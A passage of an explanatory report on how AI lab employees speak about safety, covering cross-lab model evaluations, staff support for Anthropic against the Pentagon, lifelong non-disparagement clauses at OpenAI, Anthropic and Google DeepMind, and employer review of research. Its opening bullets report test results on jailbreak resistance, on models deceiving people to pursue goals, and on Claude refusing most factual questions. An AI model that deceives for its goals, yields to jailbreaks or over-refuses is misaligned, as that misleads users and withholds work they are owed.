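- **Jailbreaks.** Claude did worse than o3 and o4-mini at resisting prompts designed to get round its safeguards. In one scenario the gap disappeared once OpenAI allowed for mistakes by its automatic grader.
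- **Made-up answers.** Claude refused to answer up to 70% of the time on tests of factual accuracy. OpenAI's reasoning models refused less but made up more.
- **Scheming.** On tests of whether models deceive people in pursuit of a goal, o3 and Sonnet 4 did best. Opus 4 and o4-mini did worse.

Anthropic also published findings that were awkward for the company. VentureBeat's *OpenAI–Anthropic cross-tests expose jailbreak and misuse risks* reports that Anthropic judged OpenAI's o3 better aligned than Claude Opus 4, but found OpenAI's other models more worrying than either Claude model it tested.

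These results are more convincing than a post on X, partly because both companies reported cases where the competitor did better. OpenAI also explained where its tests favoured one side, which a researcher writing a short angry thread about a rival is unlikely to do. Its testers had originally found the prompts for one test by attacking OpenAI's own models, so it was not surprising that Claude did well on them. OpenAI warned readers against sweeping conclusions.

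But the exercise did not remove the conflict of interest. OpenAI said it had gained outside confirmation of its own results and new situations in which to test its models. It also gained publicity. OpenAI had launched GPT-5 a few weeks before publishing, so it had less to lose by admitting weaknesses in its older models. After describing such a weakness, it several times added that GPT-5 had improved on it.

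Mutual testing may also make companies too lenient with each other. Each lab knows the other is about to publish a report on its models, which discourages unfair attacks but could discourage harsh findings too. Mutual testing only works between companies that agree to it, and xAI took no part. The public therefore learned more about two labs that already published system cards but nothing new about xAI, whose missing card had caused the argument a month earlier.

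### Staff who backed a competitor

Employees sometimes publicly support a rival, even when their own employer stands to gain from the rival's troubles. The clearest case came in early 2026, during Anthropic's dispute with the US military over how the military could use Anthropic's models. The Pentagon labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk", a designation it had previously applied only to foreign companies.

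While Anthropic was still negotiating, employees of Google and OpenAI published an open letter to their own executives. They asked the executives to put aside their differences "and stand together" in refusing to let the military use their models for domestic mass surveillance, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s Feud With Pentagon Mushrooms Into Broader Battle*. The signers also opposed letting AI choose and kill targets without human involvement. Nearly 900 people had signed the letter by 10 March, Nolan (2026) reported in *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight*.

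OpenAI's leaders did not do as the letter asked. Within hours after Anthropic's talks with the Pentagon collapsed, OpenAI reached its own agreement, seemingly on terms Anthropic had rejected. Anthropic's Dario Amodei called OpenAI's approach "safety theater" and described Sam Altman's public statements as "straight up lies". Altman replied indirectly that it was "bad for society" when companies abandoned democratic norms because they disliked who was in power.

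A few hours after Anthropic sued on 9 March, more than 30 employees of its rivals OpenAI and Google supported it with an amicus brief, a written argument from people who are not parties to a case. They included Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist. The employees asked the court for permission to file the brief in their personal capacities (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, *Jeff Dean, Google Chief Scientist, and other AI researchers at Google and OpenAI*, 2026). They argued that punishing a leading American AI company would make the country less competitive in AI.

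The OpenAI signatories were clearly acting against their financial interest, because they were asking a court to help Anthropic when their employer had just won government business that Anthropic had lost. That makes it hard to dismiss their support as marketing. It's less clear that the Google employees were acting against their financial interest, because Google owns part of Anthropic. Staff at every lab also had a reason to oppose a precedent that the government could later use against their own company.

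The support was also fairly narrow. The letter backed two limits on military use, and the brief opposed a government penalty. Employees could sign either one without thinking that Anthropic's models were safer than their own company's. Civil-liberties organisations and others outside the labs later supported Anthropic too. *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026), which they filed in June 2026 and the Electronic Frontier Foundation published, supports Anthropic's request for the judge to decide the case without a trial.

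### How to read a claim about a rival

People disagree about whether lab employees should comment on competitors' safety at all. One argument for allowing it is that they know, as few outsiders do, what competent testing looks like and how much of it a company can do before a launch. The competitor's own employees may know more, but they risk their jobs by speaking. Barak nearly stayed silent because of his conflict of interest, and a rule requiring silence would have deprived the public of a useful and largely accurate warning.

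However, rivals' employees benefit when customers and recruits lose confidence in a competitor, and they choose which lapses to publicise. The company they criticise can also dismiss a valid complaint by pointing out who made it. These are good reasons to want criticism from independent people as well, but they don't justify ignoring a missing document because an OpenAI employee was among those who pointed it out.

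The most useful question for readers to ask is whether a claim about a rival can be checked. If an employee says a rival released a model without a system card, the rival can refute that by linking to the card. Nothing the rival could produce would refute the word "reckless", so readers should look for the facts behind it and judge those instead.

Readers can also check whether the speaker's employer meets the same standard, which is easier when outside groups have compared the companies. In its *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025), the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from AI, told Anthropic to publish a full whistleblowing policy, as OpenAI had. An Anthropic employee who criticized xAI that month for not publishing one might have been right about xAI, but would have been holding it to a standard that Anthropic didn't meet. OpenAI had published system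 cards for most of its major models, but not for GPT-4.1, which may or may not count as major.

Finally, readers should check whether the speaker disclosed the conflict of interest. Naming an employer, as Barak did, tells readers which way a bias may run. Admitting that the employer has fallen short of the same standard, as Marks did, tells them more, because the speaker risks trouble at work by saying it. News reports can omit such admissions, as happened with Marks, so readers should find the original post before concluding that a speaker made none.

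## What do employment and exit contracts forbid people to say?

Lab employees can usually criticise a rival lab without breaking a contract, unless they used to work there. Many have worked for a rival, since the leading labs hire from one another, and some contracts bind employees long after they leave. Until 2024, a researcher who left OpenAI for Anthropic, a university or a government office might have promised never to criticise OpenAI or reveal that promise.

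Nearly all AI labs use confidentiality agreements, and few people object to them in principle. The disputes have been about non-disparagement clauses, which forbid even true criticism. Three labs have had to explain theirs in public: OpenAI in May 2024, Anthropic about six weeks later, and Google DeepMind in November 2026.

### How OpenAI's exit agreement worked

In *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* (Vox, 17 May 2024), the journalist Kelsey Piper revealed the exit agreement that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign. According to the passage Willison quoted on his blog, it barred them from criticising the company "for the rest of their lives" and from admitting that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and later broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity.

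Five days later Piper published a second report, based on leaked company documents, which showed how OpenAI could make such a demand:

1. While working at OpenAI, the employee earned equity in the form of profit units, which entitle the holder to a share of the company's future profits. A separate holding company managed these units. Its founding documents required anyone who left to sign a general release within 60 days or lose them.
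2. On leaving, the employee received the release. A general release is a promise not to sue the employer over anything that happened during the job, and US companies often ask for one in exchange for severance pay.
3. OpenAI's version also contained the lifelong non-disparagement clause and the ban on revealing it. An employee who had read the equity terms carefully would have expected to sign a release, but would not have expected these additions.
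4. In two cases that Piper reviewed, the employee had seven days to sign. When one of them asked for another week, OpenAI's representative held to the deadline and added that not signing could affect their equity.
5. If the employee still refused, OpenAI could cancel the units. It could also leave the units alone and shut their owner out of future share sales.

Exclusion from share sales could be almost as serious as cancellation. OpenAI's equity has no open market, so someone excluded from every sale would be unable to sell theirs, perhaps permanently. Piper reported that OpenAI switched to this threat when one departing employee declined to sign and sought legal advice.

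Employers often pay departing employees for silence, usually with money the employees would not otherwise receive. For example, an employer might offer $50,000 in severance for signing a non-disparagement clause. An employee who refuses forgoes the $50,000 but is no worse off than if the employer had offered nothing. At OpenAI, an employee with $2 million in vested equity who refused to sign would have risked losing equity they had already earned. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Vox that threatening to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual", Business Insider reported.

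Jacob Hilton, a researcher who had left OpenAI on good terms about a year earlier, confirmed this part of the story after the company released him from the agreement. He wrote that he had signed only to keep his vested equity and was offered nothing else in return. He had not planned to criticise OpenAI but was disappointed to give up the right to do so. His case suggests that the company used the agreement routinely, not just for people it expected to cause trouble.

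The secrecy clause hid these exit terms from people who could have used the information. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a post on LessWrong, pointed out that many OpenAI employees did not know about them. A recruit choosing between OpenAI and another lab could not have known either. Most employees found out only after they had resigned, when they had a week to decide whether to sign.

### Daniel Kokotajlo's refusal

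Daniel Kokotajlo left his AI governance job at OpenAI in April 2024 and refused to sign the exit agreement. The Decoder reported that, by his account, the equity he was giving up made up at least 85% of his family's net worth. *The New York Times* later put its value at about $1.7 million. If both figures are right, the family had at most $2 million, and losing the equity would have left them with at most $300,000.

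Kokotajlo told Piper that he had joined OpenAI hoping it would behave more responsibly as it got closer to artificial general intelligence, and that he had gradually lost trust in its leaders. He was free to say this because he had refused to sign the exit agreement, but he was still bound by the confidentiality agreement he had signed when he was hired. He couldn't describe non-public events that had changed his mind, so readers got his conclusion without much of the evidence.

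Refusing to sign also let him talk about the exit terms more safely than former colleagues who had signed, because he had never agreed to keep the terms secret.

Kokotajlo apparently lost nothing, because OpenAI dropped the threat a few weeks later, but neither he nor the people who signed could have known in April that it would. Some of those who signed may have had children, debts or medical bills that made an 85% loss unthinkable. When refusing a contract means risking most of their savings, most people will sign and stay silent, whatever they think of the company.

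### Altman's apology and the leaked documents

Sam Altman apologised on X the day after Piper's first report, in a post quoted in *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*. He wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people declined to sign. He admitted that the exit documents had contained a provision about cancelling equity, said it should never have been there, and called the episode "one of the few times i've been genuinely embarrassed running openai". He added that he "did not know this was happening".

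No former employee seems to have said publicly that OpenAI cancelled their equity, so Altman's claim that it never did so is probably true. That is less reassuring than it sounds, because OpenAI would not need to cancel anyone's equity if the threat worked, and by Piper's account most people who came under this pressure gave in.

Altman's claim not to have known is harder to accept. His signature is on the holding company's founding documents, dated 10 April 2023, which gave the company wide powers to cancel units or block their sale. Other senior executives had signed the exit paperwork. Gizmodo took the documents to suggest that Altman did know. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told Vox that the company had noticed the problem about a month before the report and that it was his fault it hadn't been noticed sooner.

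Altman's signature doesn't prove what he knew, because chief executives sign long documents that lawyers have drafted. The founding documents also required a release without mentioning non-disparagement, so he could have known that OpenAI had the power to cancel equity without knowing that his staff were using it to obtain lifelong silence. That is the most charitable reading that fits the evidence, and it depends on what he meant by "this". If he meant that he had never heard of the power to cancel equity, he had at least signed a document that created it.

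Some of Altman's former staff did not accept the charitable reading of his explanation. In April 2025, twelve former OpenAI employees asked to submit a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company, Fortune (2025) reported. One of them, Todor Markov, stated in a court declaration that Altman had lied to employees about how much he knew. Markov had been at OpenAI when Altman gave his explanation, so he could compare what staff heard with what the documents showed. When he made the accusation, he worked for Anthropic, a competitor. His declaration carries more weight than a post on X because courts punish people who knowingly make false declarations, but Markov could only infer what Altman knew.

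### Whom did OpenAI release?

On 23 May 2024, six days after the first Vox report, OpenAI told former employees in a letter that it had not cancelled any vested units and would not do so, whether or not they had signed. It also said it was removing non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit paperwork and releasing former employees from the old ones, except for mutual clauses, in which OpenAI had also promised not to criticise them. The letter did not resolve the threat about share sales. In late June, CNBC reported that OpenAI would let former employees sell on the same terms as current ones.

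The exception for mutual clauses left some people under their old obligations, and OpenAI did not say how many. Companies mostly agree to mutual terms with people important enough to negotiate. The group may therefore be small, but it probably includes some of the people who knew most about how OpenAI's leaders made decisions.

It was also unclear whether everyone else had received the letter, because OpenAI had not clearly said that it was writing to all former employees. Commenters on LessWrong pointed out that the old secrecy clause would still prevent anyone left out from saying so. Some suspected that the company might have skipped well-known safety researchers. Nobody produced evidence of this, but the clause would have kept any evidence hidden.

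Even former employees who did receive the letter could not speak about everything, because their confidentiality agreements still applied.

### Could former employees show that they were free to speak?

*Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* proposed a way to identify former employees bound by secret non-disparagement clauses. Those who were free to criticise OpenAI would say so in public. The others could not honestly say the same, so their silence would eventually show that they were bound, without anyone breaking a contract.

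The idea comes from "warrant canaries". A US internet company that receives a secret order for customer data may be forbidden to tell anyone. Some companies therefore published a statement that they had never received such an order, which they could delete if they received one. Readers who noticed the deletion could guess that the company had received an order.

The post listed more than 500 people who might have signed OpenAI's agreement, and found only five who had publicly reported their release. It said this mattered because some of those listed had gone on to advise governments or to test AI models for danger. A former OpenAI employee who runs safety tests on OpenAI's models has a conflict of interest if a harsh finding could cost them their savings, which is also a problem for anyone relying on the results.

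Canaries work well only if most people who can post one do. In a hypothetical group of 100 former employees, 20 are still under a clause. If 8 of the 80 who are free post a canary, 92 people stay silent, including the 20. A silent person picked at random then has a 22% chance of being under the clause, barely more than the 20% for the whole group. If 72 of the 80 post, only 28 people stay silent, and the chance rises to 71%.

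| Share of free people who post | People who stay silent | Silent people who are under a clause |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 92 | 20 (22%) |
| 50% | 60 | 20 (33%) |
| 90% | 28 | 20 (71%) |

Many people have no interest in posting. They may never have heard of the proposal, or may not want strangers asking about their contracts. The comparison with warrant canaries is also imperfect. An internet company posts its statement before any order arrives, then signals that one has arrived by removing it. Former OpenAI employees had mostly signed long before anyone suggested canaries, so they had no statement to remove. Readers could only see that someone had never posted one, which is much more ambiguous than a removal.

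A canary also doesn't cover other reasons for keeping quiet. Someone can truthfully say they have no non-disparagement obligation and still worry about their confidentiality agreement, their shares or their next job. And a canary is reliable only if people know what they signed, which many at Google DeepMind apparently didn't.

But a canary takes almost no effort to post, and it settles the question for the person who posts it. When a former employee who now tests models says that no clause limits their criticism of OpenAI, readers can stop worrying about that particular conflict. The proposal was therefore more useful for clearing named people, especially those with public responsibilities, than for working out who was still under a clause.

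### Anthropic's concealed clauses

Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded and which has presented itself as the more careful lab, faced a similar accusation. On 30 June 2024 Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, wrote that he was confident Anthropic had asked at least some employees to sign non-disparagement agreements and keep them secret. He said the company had offered at least one of them a substantial financial incentive. He did not know of Anthropic withholding vested equity, as OpenAI had threatened to, but he thought the effect on public discussion was similarly bad.

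Habryka said that he was relying on private information he couldn't share, so readers had to take his word for it. A few days later, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, confirmed much of the claim in the same thread. Anthropic had by default put non-disparagement terms into severance agreements, and also into some employment contracts outside the United States. McCandlish called the terms standard but accepted that using them routinely conflicted with the company's mission. He said that Anthropic had been removing them since 1 June, which was after the scandal at OpenAI but before Habryka's post.

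McCandlish also said that Anthropic had never tied such clauses to vested equity. Anyone who had signed one was free to say so, he said, and the company would not enforce it against people raising safety concerns. He said he regretted that some earlier agreements had been "unclear" about whether people could mention them.

Neel Nanda, a former Anthropic employee who had moved to Google DeepMind, disputed that word. He wrote that his own agreement had very explicitly forbidden him to discuss its existence or its terms, and that he didn't see how he could have misread it. He said McCandlish might not have known about the wording, and that Anthropic had since released him from the agreement. Nanda was working for a competitor, but this kind of claim about a rival deserves to be believed, because Anthropic had a copy of the agreement and could have published it if he had misdescribed it.

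The disagreement matters because a company might leave a clause vague through carelessness, but it's hard to see how carelessness would produce a clear ban on mentioning the agreement. Still, a lawyer may have copied the ban from a template without anyone at Anthropic thinking about it.

McCandlish's promise about safety concerns also left a gap. A former employee might want to write that Anthropic had misled its investors or lobbied against a law it claimed to support. Either criticism might or might not count as a concern "about safety", and a cautious person would not want to argue the point with the company's lawyers. A complete release, like the one OpenAI gave to most of its former staff, avoids the problem because nobody has to decide which criticisms count as safety concerns.

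In Anthropic's favour, it confirmed the practice within days, and people who had declined severance pay kept what they had already earned. The offer of severance pay still puts considerable pressure on someone who has just lost a job. But that person gets something in return for giving up the right to criticise, which people leaving OpenAI did not.

### Google DeepMind's lifelong clause

The most recent dispute concerns employment contracts. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer at Google DeepMind in London, resigned on 20 October 2026 over Google's military work, specifically its cloud contract with Israel and its classified AI contract with the Pentagon. Biddle (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* that she had joined in 2023 to work on routing electricity more efficiently.

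Liguori's contract barred her for life from criticising Google, but she did so anyway. Breese (2026) writes in *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* that she was always prepared to be dismissed, but quotes her as saying that the risk of "being sued by Google is different". She had come to hate the job she would have lost, but a lawsuit would have put her up against a company with a market value of about $3.5 trillion.

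Liguori's main legal worry was the non-disparagement clause rather than her duty of confidentiality, because much of what she criticised had already appeared in the press and she hadn't worked on either contract.

Andreas Kirsch, an AI researcher, wrote on X the day after her resignation that staff were scared to speak about AI safety and military uses because their contracts prohibited public criticism. Ette Media's *'Public still unaware of Google’s complicity'* (2026) reproduces his post. Two DeepMind researchers had resigned that month over military work, which had already led UK staff to check whether they had the same clause, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026).

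*The Washington Post* examined a Google employment contract and interviewed two employees for a 3 November report on a clause that staff say stops them from telling the public the truth. Wilkins (2026), in *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth*, reported that many employees had agreed to the clause as a condition of employment. Dozens joined an internal discussion, and some compared the clause to George Orwell's *1984*. Employees were still discovering the clause years after signing it, which suggests that many had never read it closely or had forgotten it. Google has not revealed how many employees the clause covers.

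A Google executive told staff that the company does not apply the restriction to people who have left, according to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026). A spokesperson told the *Post* that Google had recently removed the part of its contracts for new recruits that extended the ban beyond the end of the job. In a statement quoted in The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks*, the company pointed to internal channels for raising concerns and said it had "always encouraged an open dialogue about safety and responsibility".

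Both concessions are narrower than they might appear. If Google removed only the part about former employees, new recruits may still be unable to criticise the company while they work there. People who joined earlier still have the lifelong clause in their contracts, though an executive has said Google won't use it. Reports differ on what the executive said. Radar Digital reports that Google does not apply the clause to former staff, which describes its practice, whereas Breese reports that Google will not enforce it, which is a promise that would also cover future criticism.

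The employees therefore asked Google to remove the clause from existing contracts too. A company that never intends to use a clause loses nothing by deleting it. OpenAI released most of its former staff by letter in under a week, so the work of amending many contracts would be a weak reason to refuse.

Steinhorn (2026) reports in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* that by 1 December Google was looking at amending the old contracts, and she credits Liguori's campaign. She had spoken to Liguori and to current employees who support a union, and she quotes no commitment from Google, so her report suggests that Google was considering a change but does not establish that it had decided on one.

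The London staff may soon have another way to seek changes to the non-disparagement clause. When Steinhorn wrote, about 1,200 of them were due to vote on whether a union should negotiate for them. The campaign is mainly about military work, and its organisers want employees to be able to refuse projects on ethical grounds. DeepMind argues that a union could bargain only over things like holiday pay and hours. If that view prevails, the non-disparagement clause might also fall outside the negotiations, although it is plainly a term of employment. Either way, DeepMind would find it harder to ignore a request from 1,200 employees than one from a single recruit before signing.

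Removing the clause would not let researchers publish what they know about dangerous capabilities, although some coverage calls it an NDA (non-disclosure agreement) and suggests otherwise. Unpublished test results would stay confidential unless the law protected the person revealing them, as British law does in some circumstances.

### How the three labs' clauses compare

The three companies' clauses would all have stopped the same blog post, but they got people to agree to them in quite different ways.

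| | OpenAI, until May 2024 | Anthropic, until mid-2024 | Google DeepMind in the UK |
|---|---|---|---|
| When people signed | On leaving | On leaving with severance pay; on joining, in some countries | On joining |
| What they got for signing | Equity they had already earned | Severance pay | The job |
| Secrecy | They could not mention the agreement | At least one agreement forbade any mention of it | No reported ban on mentioning it |
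| How long it lasted | For life | For life, by Habryka's account | For life |
| Enforcement | Threatened to cancel equity or block its sale; says it never cancelled any | Says it will not enforce against safety concerns | Says it does not apply the clause to former staff |
| What changed | Released former staff except those with mutual clauses | Began removing the terms and let signers say that they had signed | Changed new contracts; reportedly considering old ones |

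OpenAI's exit agreement was the worst of the three, mainly because people who refused to sign stood to lose equity. The timing made it worse. Someone who dislikes a clause in a job offer can in theory go elsewhere, but OpenAI presented its terms after employees had spent years earning that equity.

DeepMind takes advantage of people with its clause when they join rather than when they leave. At that point they are excited about the job, can't imagine wanting to denounce it, and have little idea what they might learn there. They are promising to keep quiet about events that haven't happened yet, whereas a departing employee who signs at least knows what they are agreeing not to criticise.

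Liguori told Steinhorn that she had looked and found no other frontier lab with such a restrictive clause. That may well be true of late 2026, now that OpenAI and Anthropic have changed their terms, but it is hard to confirm because labs don't generally publish their contracts. Until May 2024, OpenAI's clause was secret, so anyone comparing the labs from outside would have missed it. DeepMind's staff could read the clause in their own contracts, and Liguori could show hers to journalists.

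A non-disparagement clause gives a company power over true statements and honest opinions, in addition to the damaging lies it can already sue over under defamation law. These true statements and honest opinions are what the public would most want to hear from someone who has worked on a dangerous technology. There is still a reasonable case for such clauses in ordinary businesses. They let two sides end a bitter dispute without a public fight, and an employee who receives a generous settlement may be happy with the trade. Companies also worry about unfair attacks from people with a grudge.

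### Why an unenforced clause can still silence people

None of the three companies is known to have sued a former employee under one of these clauses for criticising it. But Wilkins and The A.V. Club both quote a DeepMind employee who said that if the clause isn't enforceable, "the reason is to basically intimidate people."

The employee may be wrong about the motive, since companies copy clauses from old templates without much thought. But a clause can intimidate people even if the company didn't intend it to. If a former employee believes there is a 1% chance that the company would act on a critical post, and that fighting the case would cost $500,000, the expected cost of posting is $5,000. With $4 million in equity at risk, as at OpenAI, it would be $40,000. Few people would pay even $5,000 to publish a blog post when they gain little or nothing personally, because the benefit of a warning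 goes mostly to the public.

A company's assurance that it won't enforce the clause helps, but less than deleting the clause, which brings the expected cost of a post to zero. If the assurance lowers the chance of enforcement from 1% to 0.1%, the expected cost falls from $5,000 to $500, which would still deter many people from posting.

Most people don't do this calculation. They sense that speaking could end badly, but they can't easily check, because a lawyer's opinion costs money and the word "disparage" is vague. Liguori argues that "Criticism is not disparagement", but an employee who isn't sure where one becomes the other will probably avoid both.

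Fear of this kind can also last a long time without the company doing anything. If nobody speaks, the company never has to decide whether to sue, and no one finds out that it wouldn't have sued, or would have lost. Liguori did speak, and within about two weeks an executive had told her former colleagues that Google would leave people like her alone. She told Ette Media that the limits employees perceive are different from the real ones. At OpenAI, the secrecy clause made the real limits much harder to discover, because a former employee who criticised the company could not tell others that they had broken an agreement and gone unpunished.

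It is uncertain how much criticism these clauses have prevented. OpenAI's letter freed many people at once. Some then spoke up, but most did not become public critics. Perhaps they had little to criticise. Many also still owned equity in the company, had friends there or hoped to work with it again, which may have discouraged them from speaking.

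## How far do employers control what their researchers publish?

Even an employee whose contract allows criticism usually needs the employer's permission to publish research. Unlike a non-disparagement clause, which discourages people from speaking, pre-publication review lets a company change or stop a paper before anyone outside has read it.

### How does pre-publication review work?

AI labs rarely publish their review rules, and the details differ. But before a paper goes to a journal or conference, several kinds of people inside the company may read it:

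| Who reads the draft | What they look for | What they might ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Research managers | Mistakes and weak evidence | More experiments |
| Patent and trade-secret lawyers | Methods that rivals could copy | A delay, or fewer details |
| Security staff | Details that would help an attacker | Removing the instructions |
| Other lawyers | Statements that could hurt the company in court | Cutting legal conclusions |
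| Policy and communications staff | Damage to the company's reputation | Softer wording |

The employer's reviewers can approve a draft, ask for changes, delay publication or refuse permission. Researchers may also give up after a long series of requests, or avoid starting a study they expect reviewers to reject. Papers don't usually list the changes an employer requested, and a paper that never comes out leaves no public record.

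An employer's review of papers before publication can mislead the public even if every published paper is accurate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a lab's researchers finish 20 studies of its products, 10 reassuring and 10 worrying. Reviewers approve nine of the reassuring studies and five of the worrying ones. The public then sees 14 papers, of which 64% are reassuring, although only half of the 20 studies were. If reviewers also soften two of the worrying papers until they read as neutral, only three of the 14 seem worrying.

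### Google and Timnit Gebru

The best-known dispute over review took place at Google in 2020. Timnit Gebru, who led an AI ethics team there with Margaret Mitchell, had co-written a paper on the risks of large language models, the kind of AI that later powered ChatGPT. Its warnings included that such models could disadvantage marginalised groups. Google told her to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google employees from it.

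Gebru replied that she would stay only if managers met certain conditions, including telling her who had reviewed the paper. Otherwise, she would agree on a date to leave. In December Google wrote back that it accepted her resignation with immediate effect. Gebru says Google fired her. The two sides mostly agree on what happened but disagree about what to call it. "Resignation" is hard to accept as a full description, because she had offered to discuss a leaving date and Google chose one without her.

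Jeff Dean, who ran Google's AI research, said that the paper dwelt on potential harms without discussing the work under way to reduce them. Academic reviewers routinely make that sort of objection, and it may have been fair. But they would normally ask the authors to discuss the missing work, and authors can submit a rejected paper to another journal.

About three weeks after Gebru left, Reuters reported that Google had added another stage of review that year for "sensitive topics". Insurance Journal published the full investigation as *Google Adds Extra Scrutiny of Its Scientists’ Research on ‘Sensitive Topics’* (2020). Researchers had to consult legal, policy and public relations teams before working on dozens of subjects, including face analysis, China, the oil industry, self-driving vehicles and bias in Google's own services. Reuters could not establish whether Gebru's paper had gone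 through this stage.

Reuters had seen or heard of earlier versions of several papers, so it could compare them with what Google published, which readers normally can't do. One study was about recommendation systems, which choose what people see on services such as YouTube. A senior manager told the researchers working on it to "take great care to strike a positive tone", but added that this didn't mean hiding from the real challenges. The draft had raised concerns that the technology could promote disinformation, unfair results and political polarisation. The published paper instead says that such systems can promote "accurate information, fairness, and diversity of content". It no longer mentions any Google product, and it credits no Google researchers, for reasons Reuters could not discover.

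Another paper was changed less. It reported that language models can reproduce personal data and copyrighted text from their training material, including a page of a Harry Potter novel. After more than 100 emails between researchers and reviewers, Google published the finding but left out a passage on how such leaks might break copyright or European privacy law. Company lawyers had an obvious reason to want that passage removed, but the review left the central result in place, which counts in its favour.

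Mitchell told Reuters that blocking research for reasons other than its quality was "a serious problem of censorship". Google declined to comment on the investigation. Earlier that month, Dean had said that Google's researchers had published more than 200 papers on responsible AI in the past year, and that the company was improving its review process because too many checks could become cumbersome.

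Gebru's paper still came out in March 2021, and the dispute made it far more famous. By then Google had also dismissed Mitchell, saying she had broken its security rules, and had promised staff a smoother review process by the summer. Google merged its main AI research group with DeepMind in 2023. When its review process next made headlines, in 2025, the main complaint was that Google was keeping research secret from competitors.

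### What did Brundage and Kokotajlo say about OpenAI?

Two people who worked on policy and governance at OpenAI described growing limits on research in 2024. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had refused to sign the company's exit agreement that spring, was the more critical. According to Goldman (2024) in *Exodus at OpenAI*, he described a "chilling effect" on staff trying to publish research about the risks of artificial general intelligence. He also said that the company's communications and lobbying staff had gained influence over what was appropriate to publish.

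OpenAI's spokesperson told Goldman that the company was proud of its safety record and considered "rigorous debate" about AI risks crucial. The statement didn't address the claim about communications staff. But Kokotajlo gave no example of a paper that OpenAI had stopped or changed, so outsiders couldn't check the claim.

Miles Brundage left OpenAI in October 2024 after more than six years there. He had most recently advised its executives and board on whether the company and the world were ready for artificial general intelligence. In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, he gave several reasons. One was that so many people now reviewed OpenAI's output, from so many angles, that he found it hard to publish on every topic he cared about. He thought some limits were reasonable in industry and had helped write several versions of OpenAI's policies, but he wrote that "for me the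 constraints have become too much".

Brundage also wanted to be less biased. He thought people were right to question policy ideas from industry because of the financial conflicts of interest, and he was sure his own work had contained some bias. He expected policymakers to take his warnings about the speed of AI progress more seriously once he had left, since people often dismiss such warnings as hype when they come from a company's employee. He would lose access to some information about the newest systems, but he found this acceptable because plenty of evidence was already public.

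In *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*, Meyer (2024) summarised Brundage's post as saying that OpenAI had placed increasingly restrictive limits on his research. That is slightly stronger than what Brundage wrote. He attributed the problem partly to the company's prominence, and he encouraged most people who had the chance to work there to take it. His post also disclosed that Sam Altman had commented on a draft.

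OpenAI replied that it was excited to learn from his independent work. It had offered him funding, computing credits and early access to models, but he had not decided whether to accept, because that might compromise his independence or appear to.

Brundage's account is the more persuasive of the two because he was sympathetic to OpenAI and to review in general, and had helped write the rules he found too restrictive. His account also makes Kokotajlo's more believable, although Brundage did not mention lobbyists. OpenAI's leaders had objected to unflattering research before. Meyer recalls that Altman had criticised Helen Toner, then a member of OpenAI's board, for co-writing a safety paper that implicitly criticised the company.

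By March 2025 Brundage was writing much more bluntly. Nolan (2025) reports in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history* that Brundage accused OpenAI of "rewriting history" about its cautious release of GPT-2, a 2019 language model. It is hard to imagine OpenAI's reviewers approving that accusation while he worked there.

### Google DeepMind's six-month delay

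In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had introduced tougher review and a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers about generative AI, according to the summary in Nolan (2026), *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*. DeepMind said that it remained committed to publishing and was updating its policies to preserve its teams' ability to contribute to the wider research community.

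The newspaper's sources were seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Seven accounts are better evidence than one unhappy person's, though all seven scientists may have disliked the new rules.

Delaying a paper does less harm to the public than blocking it, but six months is a long time in AI. If a lab waits that long to publish a weakness it found in a model, customers may already have moved to the model's successor. The paper will still help other scientists, but it will come too late for people who had to decide whether to trust the original model.

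Researchers also told the *Financial Times* that DeepMind had held back work showing its own models performing worse and work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models, according to Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*. The second claim is more surprising, because a company that cared only about looking better than its rivals would have published the work on OpenAI. Perhaps DeepMind wanted to avoid a public fight in which OpenAI's researchers would start looking for flaws in Google's products. If the researchers' accounts are accurate, the public lost information about both companies.

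Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, who runs the AI startup Iris.ai, told The Next Web that it was hard to imagine DeepMind releasing something like AlphaFold, its system for predicting protein shapes, as readily under the new rules. But her company makes AI tools for science and benefits from free research. And the reported embargo covered generative AI, so it might well not apply to a future AlphaFold.

DeepMind may have lost some staff because of its stricter publication rules. Zeki Data, a firm that tracks where researchers work, found that in mid-2023 DeepMind was hiring about 12 researchers and engineers for each one who left, but by the third quarter of 2026 it was hiring only about two. Zeki's founder told Nolan that the decline coincided with the new rules, but it also coincided with rivals offering enormous pay and shares that were not yet publicly traded. Of the people who left in the past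 year, 60% went to Anthropic, Meta or OpenAI, which most people would not choose if freedom to publish were their main concern.

### Did OpenAI hold back economic research?

Tom Cunningham, an economist, left OpenAI in September 2025. In a farewell message to colleagues, he described a tension between doing serious research and acting as the company's "de facto advocacy arm", according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025), which summarises reporting by WIRED. At least one other member of his team had also left. Anonymous insiders told WIRED that OpenAI had grown wary of publishing findings about economic harms such as job losses, and preferred good news, like a report that its AI saved users 40 to 60 minutes a day.

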